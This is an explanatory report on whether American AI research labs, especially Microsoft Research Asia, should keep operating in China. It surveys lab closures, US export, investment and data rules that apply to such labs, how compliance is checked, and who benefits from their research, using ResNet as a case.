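# Should American AI research labs keep operating in China? Restrictions, closure and the arguments for each

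## Which American AI labs have worked in China, and what are the choices now?

American technology companies have run research laboratories in China since the 1990s. The best known, Microsoft Research Asia, opened in Beijing in 1998 and still does artificial intelligence (AI) research there. IBM, Google and Amazon also had AI labs in Beijing or Shanghai but have closed them. Officials in Washington and executives at Microsoft have debated for several years whether the remaining work should continue. Defenders say the labs let American firms hire Chinese scientists who would not, or could not, move to the United States. Critics worry that these scientists later take what they have learned to Chinese competitors, and that the research helps the Chinese army and police. Part of that worry comes from military-civil fusion, the Chinese state's strategy of putting civilian research and companies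 to military use.

Google announced an AI lab in Beijing in December 2017. Within five weeks, MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) asked whether an American company should help China with technologies that save lives but also strengthen a surveillance state. In 2019 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer, said Google's work in China was "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military". Heston and Zwetsloot (2020) report this remark in *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* and note that Google and Microsoft dispute such claims.

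### What counts as a research lab

A corporate research lab employs scientists to find new methods, which they often publish. A product engineering centre builds and maintains the company's products, and a sales office finds customers. Heston and Zwetsloot, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, divide the technical work into three types. Basic research is the search for foundational breakthroughs in AI, applied research is the use of AI methods on known problems, and experimental development is the creation of prototypes and products. Inventing a new design for an image-recognition program would be basic research, teaching that program to read X-rays would be applied research, and writing the software that a hospital installs would be development.

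More than half of the labs that Heston and Zwetsloot examined did at least two types of work. The word "lab" is also partly branding. A Google representative told the researchers that the company used to call some of its sites "AI centers" and now calls groups doing the same work Google Research locations.

In China, Microsoft runs a research lab, Microsoft Research Asia, and a large engineering arm, Microsoft Software Technology Center Asia. The head of the engineering arm, Zhang Qi, became chairman of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific R&D Group on 28 September 2026. According to the Chinese-language notice of the appointment, Sina's *紫竹高新区企业| 微软公司任命张祺博士为微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026), Zhang founded a search-advertising team that brought in more than $10 billion over nine years, and he also worked with Microsoft Research Asia to turn its research into products. A report that Microsoft is cutting or moving staff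 in China may therefore concern only the engineering arm.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, chose Kai-Fu Lee to build the lab. Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher who later left for Google and now runs a venture capital firm, set it up near Tsinghua University, one of China's leading technical universities. It was first called Microsoft Research China. *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*, a January 2024 New York Times story reproduced by tech4sn, recounts the lab's history. Gates saw a chance to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". The early researchers worked on speech recognition, computer vision and understanding ordinary language, and the lab became one of the world's most important in these fields. Its most famous product is ResNet, an image-recognition design from 2015.

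A managing director of the lab gave outsiders much the same reason for its existence, saying that Microsoft could not hire enough researchers in the United States and did not believe that all the best ones would come there. Heston and Zwetsloot found that companies nearly always name local talent as the main reason for putting an AI lab abroad. Their study treats lower costs and access to the local market as secondary reasons, but notes that companies dislike admitting that lower costs are a reason.

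Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists the lab's current research areas as computing fundamentals, intelligent interactions, "multi-modal" perception (software that handles images and sound as well as text), AI and society, and AI for industry and science. The lab now has people outside Asia, in Vancouver, as well as in Beijing, Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

Microsoft's description of its research lab in China gives no headcount. The New York Times put it at 200 people, attributing the figure to people at Microsoft rather than to a company statement. Larger numbers in the press tend to count a different group. Reuters, for example, reported that Microsoft offered transfers abroad to 1,000 engineers in China in 2024. If the figure of 200 is about right, most of those engineers must have worked outside the lab. Microsoft also said in 2018 that it had invested more than $1 billion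 in research and development in China over ten years, but that sum covers its engineers as well as the lab.

The lab matters in the debate more because of its former staff than its size. They have taken senior posts at Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the AI company DeepSeek, and helped found Megvii, a facial recognition firm that has supplied the Chinese surveillance system.

### How many labs there were in 2019

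The most careful count of American AI labs abroad dates from October 2019. Heston and Zwetsloot searched company websites and news reports, checked their lists with the companies, and found 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Twenty were in the United States. About six, or 10 percent, were in China, and Israel had the same share.

Most labs outside North America and Europe did more development than research. Google's centre in Beijing was an exception, at least when it opened, because Google had announced it as a basic research centre.

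American AI research in China at the time was probably somewhat wider than the count of about six labs suggests. The count includes only what four companies called AI labs, and it doesn't measure the labs' size. Heston and Zwetsloot found no public AI labs at Amazon, which had folded its AI researchers into product teams, or at Apple, which did not discuss its research. Yet Amazon had opened an AI lab in Shanghai in 2018, a year before the count's cut-off date. Intel and Nvidia also had AI labs but fell outside the study. A second measure, based on the skills people list on LinkedIn, placed 68 percent of the AI staff of six companies (the same four plus Amazon and Apple) in the United States, but it probably misses people in China, where LinkedIn had far fewer users.

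### What has closed since

Most of those labs' neighbours have gone. The closures and cuts, in order, are these:

- 2019: Google's AI China Center in Beijing. Its founder, Fei-Fei Li, and her co-leader, Jia Li, had both left for Stanford University by November 2018, as TechNode (2018) reported. In a note to its launch announcement, Google dates the end of the centre to two years after its opening and adds that the company does no AI research in China.
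- January 2021: IBM's China Research Laboratory in Beijing, after 25 years. It had worked on big data, cloud computing and "cognitive computing", IBM's term for much of its AI, according to Synced's *IBM Closes China Research Laboratory* (2021).
- August 2024: IBM's China Development Lab and China Systems Lab, which wrote application software and mainframe systems. They employed nearly 1,700 people, by the count in Caixin Global's *IBM Pulls R&D Units Out of China in Latest Withdrawal* (2024).
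- January or February 2025: Microsoft's IoT & AI Insider Lab in Shanghai, which dated from 2019 and helped with the development of AI and internet-connected devices in China. Chen, in *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China*, found the rooms dark and the logo gone. Microsoft Research Asia's own Shanghai site is in another district, and the company still lists it.
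- July 2025: Amazon's AI lab in Shanghai, part of its cloud division. It had worked on language processing and on tools for AI developers, and it played a key part in creating the Deep Graph Library, a free tool for training AI models on networks of linked data, as SiliconANGLE's *AWS reportedly shutters AI research lab in Shanghai* (2025) describes.
- June 2026: between 200 and 400 jobs at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, in Beijing and Shanghai. Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, took the estimate from two people whom the cuts affected, and called them at least the third round of downsizing in two years. These were engineering jobs.

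Some sources date IBM's departure from China to 2024 and others to 2025. Both dates refer to its development labs. IBM announced their closure in August 2024 and completed the layoffs in October, but many of the staff kept working for a time, and the legal entity behind the labs, IBM China Ventures, shut only on 1 March 2025, according to *IBM Shuts Down China R&D Division* (Qian, 2025). IBM's research lab had already stopped operating as a separate lab in January 2021. IBM told Qian (2021), in *IBM to Shake Up China R&D Labs to Focus on AI*, that it was merging the lab with its other development units, so some of the researchers may have carried on under another name until 2024.

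The evidence that these companies pulled back because of a security risk is patchy. IBM's sales in China were falling, and the Azure cuts came as both governments tightened their rules on moving data across borders. Amazon's lab is the only one where an insider blamed politics. AFP's *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI lab* (2025) quotes the scientist Wang Minjie, who attributed the closure to "the strategic adjustment between China and the United States". Amazon was also cutting jobs across its cloud division that month. But Wang said that the Deep Graph Library had brought Amazon's shopping business nearly $1 billion in revenue, a figure that TrendForce repeats from Chinese media. If that is even roughly right, poor results are an unlikely reason for the closure.

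### Who is left in late 2026

Microsoft is a clear example of an American company that still runs an AI lab in China. In September 2026, Microsoft Research Asia was advertising for senior and principal researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, which suggests that Microsoft was not about to close the lab.

It is harder to tell whether the other large firms run AI labs in China. The New York Times named Apple and Tesla as the other big American technology companies with a foothold there, but that may mean factories and shops. Apple has long kept quiet about where its AI researchers work. TrendForce names Intel among the companies pulling back. There is no good public evidence that Apple, Tesla, Intel, Nvidia or AMD runs an AI research lab in China comparable with Microsoft's, though smaller teams inside their engineering offices can't be ruled out. Most of the debate is therefore about Microsoft's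 lab, but a law would apply to other companies too.

### What Microsoft considered

By 2023 American officials were asking whether Microsoft could still keep a lab in Beijing. The Biden administration questioned the company about the lab while drafting the outbound investment rules, which ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and require investors to report others. In September 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that China brought in 1.5 percent of the company's sales, which would be a little over $3 billion of $212 billion.

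American export controls, an older set of rules, were already affecting the work. They govern sending listed goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, or releasing them to foreign nationals. The controls on advanced chips and AI models left Microsoft's engineers in China without some of the tools their colleagues elsewhere could use.

In August 2026 Reuters published the fullest account so far of what followed, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried. In 2023 Microsoft considered leaving the Chinese market altogether because some executives thought it brought too much geopolitical risk for too little money. It stayed because Chinese companies with customers abroad, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, were paying for its cloud services, and because it wanted to keep its access to Chinese engineers. Two people told Reuters that Microsoft had also considered shutting the research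 lab but decided instead to relocate some of its top talent. In 2024 it offered 1,000 engineers posts in the United States and three other Western countries, but only about a third accepted.

In January 2024, Peter Lee, who then led Microsoft Research, said in a statement to The New York Times, "There has been no discussion or advocacy to close Microsoft Research Asia." Four people cited in the same article said that the idea of shutting or moving the lab had come up, but that Microsoft's leaders wanted to keep it in China.

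Lee's denial is hard to reconcile with these accounts. He spoke on the record, but he led an organisation whose researchers had plenty of other offers and might have taken a hint of closure as a reason to leave. The contrary accounts are anonymous, but they reached two news organisations more than two years apart and agree on the main point. Most likely, people at Microsoft discussed closing the lab and the company's leaders rejected the idea, perhaps before anyone formally proposed it. It is unclear how close the lab came to closing, because Reuters gives no date for the discussion about it and Microsoft's spokesperson did not address questions about the company's deliberations. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported in October that Lee was leaving the company, which will lose one of the lab's senior defenders.

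Since those discussions, Chinese companies have begun to offer strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Reuters describes the Kimi models as increasingly competitive with Western ones and far cheaper. Opponents of closure could argue that China no longer needs an American lab, so closing one would achieve little. Supporters could argue that the people these labs trained have already helped China to catch up.

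### The four options

The first option is for Washington to add no new limits. The lab would continue to operate under existing law and its owner's rules. Among prominent people, Gates comes closest to this view. He favours engagement with China and has backed the Beijing lab for years.

Restricted operation keeps the lab open but limits its topics, partners, hiring, computing power or access to the parent company's technology. Microsoft already does some of this voluntarily, such as keeping quantum computing out of the lab. The remaining questions are whether to go further and whether the government should make the limits binding. Smith, the best-known advocate of this general approach, told The New York Times that "guardrails and controls are critical, while engagement remains vital."

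Relocation means moving staff and their projects to another country while keeping the team employed. Microsoft is the main example and the main advocate. It opened a site in Vancouver that two people described as a backup in case more researchers have to leave China. Relocation depends on staff agreeing to go, and if two-thirds refuse, as they did in 2024, the company has in practice closed most of the lab.

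Closure means ending the work in China, either because a company chooses to or because the law requires it. The Microsoft executives who wanted to leave the country in 2023 favored something close to voluntary closure. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the leading advocate of closure by law, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban American companies from doing AI research in China. Such a ban would affect not only Microsoft but any American company with even a few AI researchers in a Shanghai engineering office.

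## What restrictions do these labs already work under?

As of December 2026, no American law bars companies from running AI research labs in China. Senator Hawley's bill would create such a ban, but the existing legal limits come from rules with broader aims. The Commerce Department controls exports of chips, software and technical knowledge, the Treasury regulates investment, and the Justice Department restricts access to Americans' personal data. Microsoft has added its own limits, some of which go well beyond what the law requires.

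### Chips and rented computing

US export controls on chips apply to a Beijing lab even if its owner is American, because they depend mainly on where the chips go. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The Biden administration updated the restrictions every year until 2024 to close gaps, as Dohmen explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025).

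For years, a lab in Beijing could rent chips over the internet from a data centre abroad, even if shipping those chips to Beijing required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

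Commerce narrowed this opening on 19 November 2026. Its new rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

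The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, and that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule is in force, but Commerce will take comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

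Microsoft's lab probably falls outside this rule because its ultimate parent is headquartered in Redmond, Washington. But the condition also covers any company with its own headquarters in China, which could arguably include a subsidiary that Microsoft has incorporated and runs in Beijing. The same rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Singapore, but it exempts qualifying buyers with an American parent as long as the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore equip its Singapore lab with chips that it would need a licence to send to Beijing.

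A bill in Congress would make where a company is headquartered matter less. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House has passed, defines remote access as access by any "foreign person" through a network. That would include a Chinese researcher employed by Microsoft. The bill would let the Commerce Department restrict this access, and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

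### Technical knowledge, American staff and listed partners

Export controls also apply to the information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. Microsoft would need a licence to share the detailed design of an advanced AI chip with its lab in Beijing, whether by email or in a meeting. Explaining the design to a Chinese citizen in Seattle also counts as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rules are based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so moving a Chinese researcher to Vancouver gives that person access to chips but not automatically to controlled information.

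Most AI research involves no controlled knowledge. The Commerce Department's control list does not cover general knowledge of how to design and train neural networks, and the rules largely exempt published research.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the trained parameters, or "weights", of some advanced AI models to the list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry. The limits on AI models for Microsoft's engineers in China, which Reuters reported in The Standard, are therefore hard to trace to a regulation. They probably come more from Microsoft's own caution, or from OpenAI, which does not offer its services in China.

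Another Commerce rule limits what Americans may do even when no American product is involved. US citizens, permanent residents and companies may not support Chinese military intelligence or programmes for weapons of mass destruction without a licence. Since October 2022 they have also needed a licence to help make the most advanced chips in China. An American manager in Beijing may supervise civilian research on image recognition, but would need a licence to advise an advanced chip factory on its production line.

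The Entity List also affects the lab's choice of partners. This is Commerce's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American items. Dohmen records that Commerce added the Institute of Computing Technology in 2022, the University of Science and Technology of China in 2024 and the AI company Zhipu in 2025. The first two belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. For most organisations on the list, the licence requirement also covers ordinary American software and unpublished technical material that a company could send to others in China without a licence.

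In September 2025 Commerce issued a rule extending these controls to companies owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the rule that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Unless Commerce extends it again, Microsoft will then have to check who owns its partners as well as the partners' names.

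Microsoft may already be more careful than the list requires. In April 2025 it stopped providing its office software to Sun Yat-sen University, which is not on the list but houses a supercomputing centre that is. Trivium China guesses in *Is Microsoft quiet-quitting China?* (2025) that the company did this to reduce its sanctions risk, either on its own initiative or under pressure from Washington.

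### The Treasury's investment rules

The outbound investment rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, cover more than buying shares in Chinese companies. An American company also makes a "covered transaction" if it acquires, leases or develops property or operations in China, knowing that this will lead a Chinese entity to do listed work in AI, chips or quantum technology. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) defines an entity as Chinese if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in China, so Microsoft's own Chinese subsidiary counts as one.

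For AI, the rules distinguish between transactions that they ban and transactions that a company must report:

- The Treasury bans a transaction if the Chinese entity develops an AI system with more than 10²⁵ computing operations of training, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also bans the transaction, whatever the system's size, if the entity intends the system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance.
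- A company must report a transaction if the system takes more than 10²³ operations to train, or if the developer intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots.

Meta needed slightly less than 10²³ operations to train the smallest version of its Llama 2 language model in 2023. Much of a research lab's work therefore falls below both thresholds. Developing a quantum computer of any size is banned. The rules count design research and prototypes as development, so making no products does not exempt a lab. None of the exceptions depends on whether the lab publishes its results.

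One exception, very important to a lab like Microsoft's, covers dealings between an American company and a foreign subsidiary in which it holds more than half the votes. The parent may support any work that is not on the Treasury's list. It may also support listed work, as long as the support only "maintains" what the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025.

The exception does not cover everything a long-established lab might do next. Suppose a Beijing subsidiary has trained small image models for years and in 2026 wants to train its first model above 10²⁵ operations. On the most natural reading, this would be a new activity, and the parent could not lease a building full of servers in Beijing for it. The exception would still cover more small image models. The text does not define how much a lab can enlarge or change a project before it stops "maintaining" the old one.

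Until December 2025 the programme rested on an executive order Biden issued under emergency powers. Congress then passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defence law. As HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains, the act gives the programme its own basis in statute, so a later president could not end it simply by revoking Biden's order.

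The act also requires new regulations, which the Treasury proposed on 22 October 2026. The proposal would ban investment in Chinese entities that develop any AI system, whereas the current rules ban some of these investments and require notice of others (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules*, 2026). It would drop the computing thresholds because the technology is changing too fast for a single number to identify advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). It would also expand the definition of an AI system to include anything that runs on a model, such as robots and autonomous vehicles. Only investments above $50,000 would be covered, as Wiseman and Tang reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Comments close on 7 December, and the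 Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rules apply in the meantime.

A flat ban could restrict an American lab much more, even if the Treasury keeps the exception for subsidiaries word for word. At present, a parent company can pay for new AI work in Beijing that stays below the thresholds and has no listed purpose, because the Treasury's list doesn't cover it. If all AI development goes on the list, the lab could rely only on the permission to maintain what it was doing before, and Microsoft's lawyers would have to argue that each new project continued an old one. If the Treasury also narrows or removes the exception, the rule could come close to the closure by law that Hawley wants.

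### Personal data and Pentagon systems

A Justice Department rule restricts the access that people and companies in China and five other countries have to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data. The rule took effect in April 2025, and its requirements for audits and checks on partners followed that October. Under this rule too, a subsidiary that an American company has registered in China counts as a Chinese company, and the restrictions also apply to its staff who live there.

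The rule applies to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 and the health or financial records of more than 10,000, even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. Some dealings, such as selling the data to a Chinese company, are illegal. Employing people in China who can see the data is legal only if the company follows federal security requirements, which in practice means keeping usable records away from those employees. Routine business between a parent and its subsidiary, such as payroll, is exempt, but research would be hard to fit into that exemption.

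A Beijing team that wants to train a model to read X-rays therefore cannot simply receive the scans of 20,000 American patients. It can use Chinese scans, subject to Chinese law. It can also use open collections that anyone can download, because the rule does not cover data that is already lawfully and widely available.

The rule seems to have affected Microsoft's cloud staff more than its AI staff. Several employees linked the Azure job cuts of June 2026 to tighter data rules, but Feng reports that the cuts did not affect Microsoft's AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou or its main engineering arm. This may be because the cloud engineers needed access to customers' systems and the AI teams mostly did not.

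The defence law that contained the COINS Act also bars engineers in China from working on the Pentagon's cloud systems. Microsoft had used such engineers for nearly a decade (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). The ban matters little to a research lab unless its staff also help maintain products the Pentagon uses.

### Microsoft's own limits

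The fullest public account of the limits that Microsoft has set for itself is still the New York Times article of January 2024, which tech4sn reproduces. Some of them came from the company and some from people who knew about the matter:

- Microsoft restricts the lab's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (images, video and sound that AI produces).
- It keeps the lab's researchers away from politically sensitive work.
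- It does not let the lab hire or work with students and researchers from universities with links to the Chinese military.
- It kept researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft was building into its products.

Researchers at the lab's site in Vancouver can use OpenAI's systems and the computing power they need, so the last restriction depends on where people work. It also seems inconsistent with Microsoft's business in China, since the company gives Chinese corporate customers access to OpenAI's models through Azure, according to the Reuters account. Microsoft may treat the two differently because using a finished model is different from joining a team that studies it before its release.

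Reuters reports that Brad Smith told lawmakers in 2023 that Microsoft does no research in China on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies. Microsoft made a weaker claim to The New York Times a few months later, when it spoke of "restrictions" on quantum work, which could allow some of it. Smith's statement deserves more weight because lying to Congress is a crime. However, "other sensitive technologies" is vague, and he can hardly have meant all of AI.

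Some of these limits go further than the law. No American rule stops a Beijing lab from studying synthetic media or civilian facial recognition, and none required Microsoft to keep its Chinese staff away from GPT-4. Other limits overlap with the investment rules, which already forbid new quantum computing work and facial recognition that the developer intends for mass surveillance. But none of the reported limits caps the size of the models the lab may train or requires it to publish its work. Microsoft can also relax any of them without telling anyone, whereas Commerce and the Treasury have to announce changes to their rules.

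### One project under every rule

A team in Beijing wants to train a model that identifies plant diseases from photographs. It plans to rent 64 Nvidia H100 chips in a Japanese data centre for three weeks and to publish the model and a paper about it. One member is an intern pursuing a doctorate at the University of Science and Technology of China.

The team can probably rent the 64 chips. They stay in Japan, so nobody exports them to China, and together they have about one million units of processing performance, a twelfth of the new limit. But the limit seems to apply to everything a data centre provides to companies with headquarters in China. If Commerce treated the lab as one of those companies, the owner of a Japanese data centre with large Chinese customers might need a licence, or might turn the team away to be safe. Putting the same chips in the lab's own basement in Beijing would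 need a licence.

The investment rules are unlikely to stop the project. If the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, which is normal for training, they will perform about 4.6 × 10²² operations in three weeks. That is less than half the amount that requires notice to the Treasury, and at that rate the team would need more than twelve years to reach the amount that triggers the ban. Renting computers in Japan is also not an investment in Chinese property. Under the October proposal, the amount of computation would no longer matter, but the lab could point out that it has been developing image-recognition models, including ResNet, since long before 2025.

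The Justice Department's rule does not apply to the photographs because they show leaves. It could apply to pictures of people, since it treats images of faces as biometric identifiers once somebody has put them into a system for recognising people. The team would need the federal security measures to access a private database of that kind with more than 1,000 Americans in it, but probably not to access a collection of holiday photographs.

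The intern is the hardest part. The student's university is on the Entity List, but the student is not, and Commerce does not forbid the lab to employ people who study there. However, if the intern took unpublished code or software back to a supervisor, that could count as an export to the university. The lab would have to keep the unpublished material on its own systems until the paper came out. Microsoft's internal ban might exclude the student altogether if the company counts this university as linked to the military. The New York Times article names no universities, and Microsoft's list of those it avoids is not public.

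Publishing the paper should cause no trouble with the Commerce Department, and the control on model weights is no longer in effect. The American manager who approves the project is also safe unless someone plans to use the model for weapons or military intelligence.

The original project, a fairly typical one for an academic-style lab, could go ahead without a government licence or notification, but small changes could bring it under restrictions. If the team wanted its model to generate realistic photographs of people, Microsoft's limit on synthetic media would apply, though no American law would. If the team meant to sell the model to the police for tracking people in crowds, the work would be on the Treasury's banned list at any size.

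### Who checks

Microsoft does most of the compliance checking itself. It determines whether a piece of technology needs an export licence, estimates how many operations a training run will take and judges whether a transaction falls under the Treasury's rules. The government usually learns of a project only if the company applies for a licence, files a notice or reports a mistake. The government can also open its own investigation, but no American agency routinely inspects corporate labs in Beijing.

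The Treasury's system relies heavily on companies to police themselves. A parent must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its subsidiary from making a banned transaction. The Treasury judges those steps by factors such as staff training, written controls and audits, which the parent designs and runs. The parent can report a permitted transaction up to 30 days after completing it, and may receive only an automatic receipt in reply. The programme received about 100 notices in its first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The Treasury's partial list of senders includes venture capital firms, asset managers, banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs, but not technology companies with their own labs.

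The penalties are high enough for a large company to take the rules seriously. The Treasury can fine an offender $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can order it to undo the deal. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. A company's lawyers will probably stop any project that clearly breaks the law, but they are less likely to stop one that depends on a generous reading of a word like "maintains".

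The Treasury keeps notices confidential, although it may share them with Congress and allied governments, and Commerce does not normally disclose licence applications. So outsiders cannot find out whether Microsoft has ever filed a notice about its Beijing lab or decided that it did not need to.

No agency is responsible for checking that Microsoft keeps to the limits it sets itself, and the history of the Pentagon's cloud is a reason not to take those limits on trust. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this by using "digital escorts", which let engineers in China maintain the systems. Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about this until ProPublica exposed it in 2025. As the customer, the Pentagon had far more right to ask questions than the public has about a research lab. Nothing similar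 has come to light at Microsoft Research Asia, but the case shows that a large arrangement can escape notice for years even when the government has a contract and a strong interest in knowing about it.

Outsiders can check some of the limits by reading the lab's papers, which list the authors and their universities and often state which chips the team used. Anyone who looked would see a series of quantum computing papers from Beijing or a co-author from a military university. The papers don't cover unpublished projects, rejected job applicants or which OpenAI models the Beijing staff can use. For those, the public has to rely on what Microsoft says and what employees tell reporters.

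## Who gains from the research done in these labs?

A company in Seattle or Shenzhen can use a published result from a Beijing lab as soon as the paper is online, though the lab's owner may get a head start. Researchers also take what they have learned with them when they change jobs. Economists call these benefits to people or firms other than the lab's owner spillovers. Much of the argument over these labs is about which country the spillovers help most.

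### The ResNet paper

MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), by Matt Sheehan, is the most detailed attempt to follow one discovery. It traces the ResNet paper, which four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published in December 2015. That paper received 25,256 citations between 2014 and July 2019, more than any other paper in any academic field.

An image-recognition network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. More layers should let the network recognise more complicated patterns, but by 2015 researchers had found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made a network less accurate, even on the pictures it had trained on.

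The four researchers added a shortcut around every block of two or three layers. If a block receives the signal *x* and its layers compute *F*(*x*), the block passes on *F*(*x*) + *x* instead of *F*(*x*) alone. The layers only have to learn the difference, or "residual", between the input and the desired output. Where a block isn't needed, its layers can keep *F*(*x*) close to zero and let the signal through almost unchanged, so extra layers do little harm. The team trained a network of 152 layers this way, eight times as many as a leading design of the year before, and won two of the most important image-recognition contests of 2015.

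The team put the paper online as soon as it won, and Microsoft's competitors quickly adopted the method. By 2017 Google's DeepMind was using it in AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go better than any human. According to *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, the method also powers Tesla's Autopilot. Sheehan thinks Microsoft's lead was short. He suspects the company gained more from the lab's reputation, which helped it recruit the next generation of computer science graduates.

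The authors were harder to recruit than the paper was to obtain. All four had earned their degrees at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none seems to have lived or worked outside China before. By 2019 all four had left Microsoft. Kaiming He, the lead author, joined Facebook's AI lab in California in 2016. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, the facial recognition company. Shaoqing Ren founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing, with two other former members of the lab.

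Microsoft paid for the research, but anyone could use the idea, and three of the four people who knew it best went to Chinese companies. Sheehan nevertheless thinks that Facebook, an American competitor with no AI lab in China, "landed the biggest prize" by hiring the paper's most celebrated author.

This case may not generalise, because Sheehan picked the most successful paper he could find. Most papers from any lab change very little, so they produce hardly any benefit to divide up. ResNet was also unusually easy to copy, since it made one addition to a method already in wide use. A discovery that depended on more know-how might have stayed with Microsoft for longer.

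### If Washington had closed the lab in 2012

Sheehan also asks what would have happened if American officials had forced Microsoft to close the lab in 2012. Kaiming He and Jian Sun had been working together for three years by then. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet there, and Sun might have kept working for American companies instead of joining Megvii. Or they might have continued their work at a Chinese institution, such as the Institute of Deep Learning, which the search company Baidu founded in 2013. Sheehan expects that Baidu or a Chinese university would still have published the result, but a government or military lab might have kept it secret.

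Supporters of closure can point to the move to Seattle, and opponents can point to the secret military lab. Sheehan does not say how likely either was, and there is no good way to find out. The military lab is probably the least likely, because these researchers had built their careers on open publication and international prizes.

All of these alternatives assume that the team would have made the discovery anyway. Sheehan mentions only two of the four as already working together in 2012, so a closure might have kept the team from forming. But other people were close to the same idea. In May 2015, seven months before ResNet, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland published "highway networks", which also carried signals past layers but controlled them with adjustable gates. ResNet was simpler and became far more widely used. Still, the overlap suggests that the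 field would have lost a year or two at most without the Beijing lab.

A closure in 2012 would therefore have made little lasting difference to what the world knows about deep networks. It could have changed where four very able people worked, but they might have gone either to America or to Chinese employers sooner than they did, so the example does little to support either side.

Sheehan is more confident that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the lab in 1998. He may well be right, but closing the lab in 2026 would not necessarily slow China down by a similar amount. Baidu's institute was the first of its kind in China when it opened in 2013, whereas a researcher who leaves Microsoft today can choose among many Chinese AI companies. Sheehan ended his study by calling for better data on where AI researchers go. *Have Top Chinese AI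 Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) has since begun to provide it.

### Products, revenue and a "listening post"

Microsoft has also used the lab's research in its own products. Sheehan mentions Windows software, Xbox graphics and a much better way of typing Chinese and other character-based languages. He doesn't say how much any of this earned, and Microsoft's accounts don't show the lab's contribution separately. The closest thing to an estimate of commercial value is the figure of nearly $1 billion for Amazon's Deep Graph Library.

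The broadest economic case for staying comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders have included Microsoft and other technology companies. In ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (May 2026), Rodrigo Balbontin argues that American companies earn money in China that would otherwise go to Chinese competitors, and that they can spend it on research at home. Their affiliates in China and Hong Kong had sales of over $640 billion in 2023 and sold about 70 percent of what they produced to local customers. The affiliates' inflation-adjusted research spending rose from just over $3 billion in 2014 to nearly $7 billion in 2023.

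Very little of that $7 billion can have gone to AI labs, because the figure covers every industry from manufacturing to retail. If Microsoft's lab has about 200 people and spends half a million dollars a year on each, which is probably a high estimate, it would cost $100 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the total.

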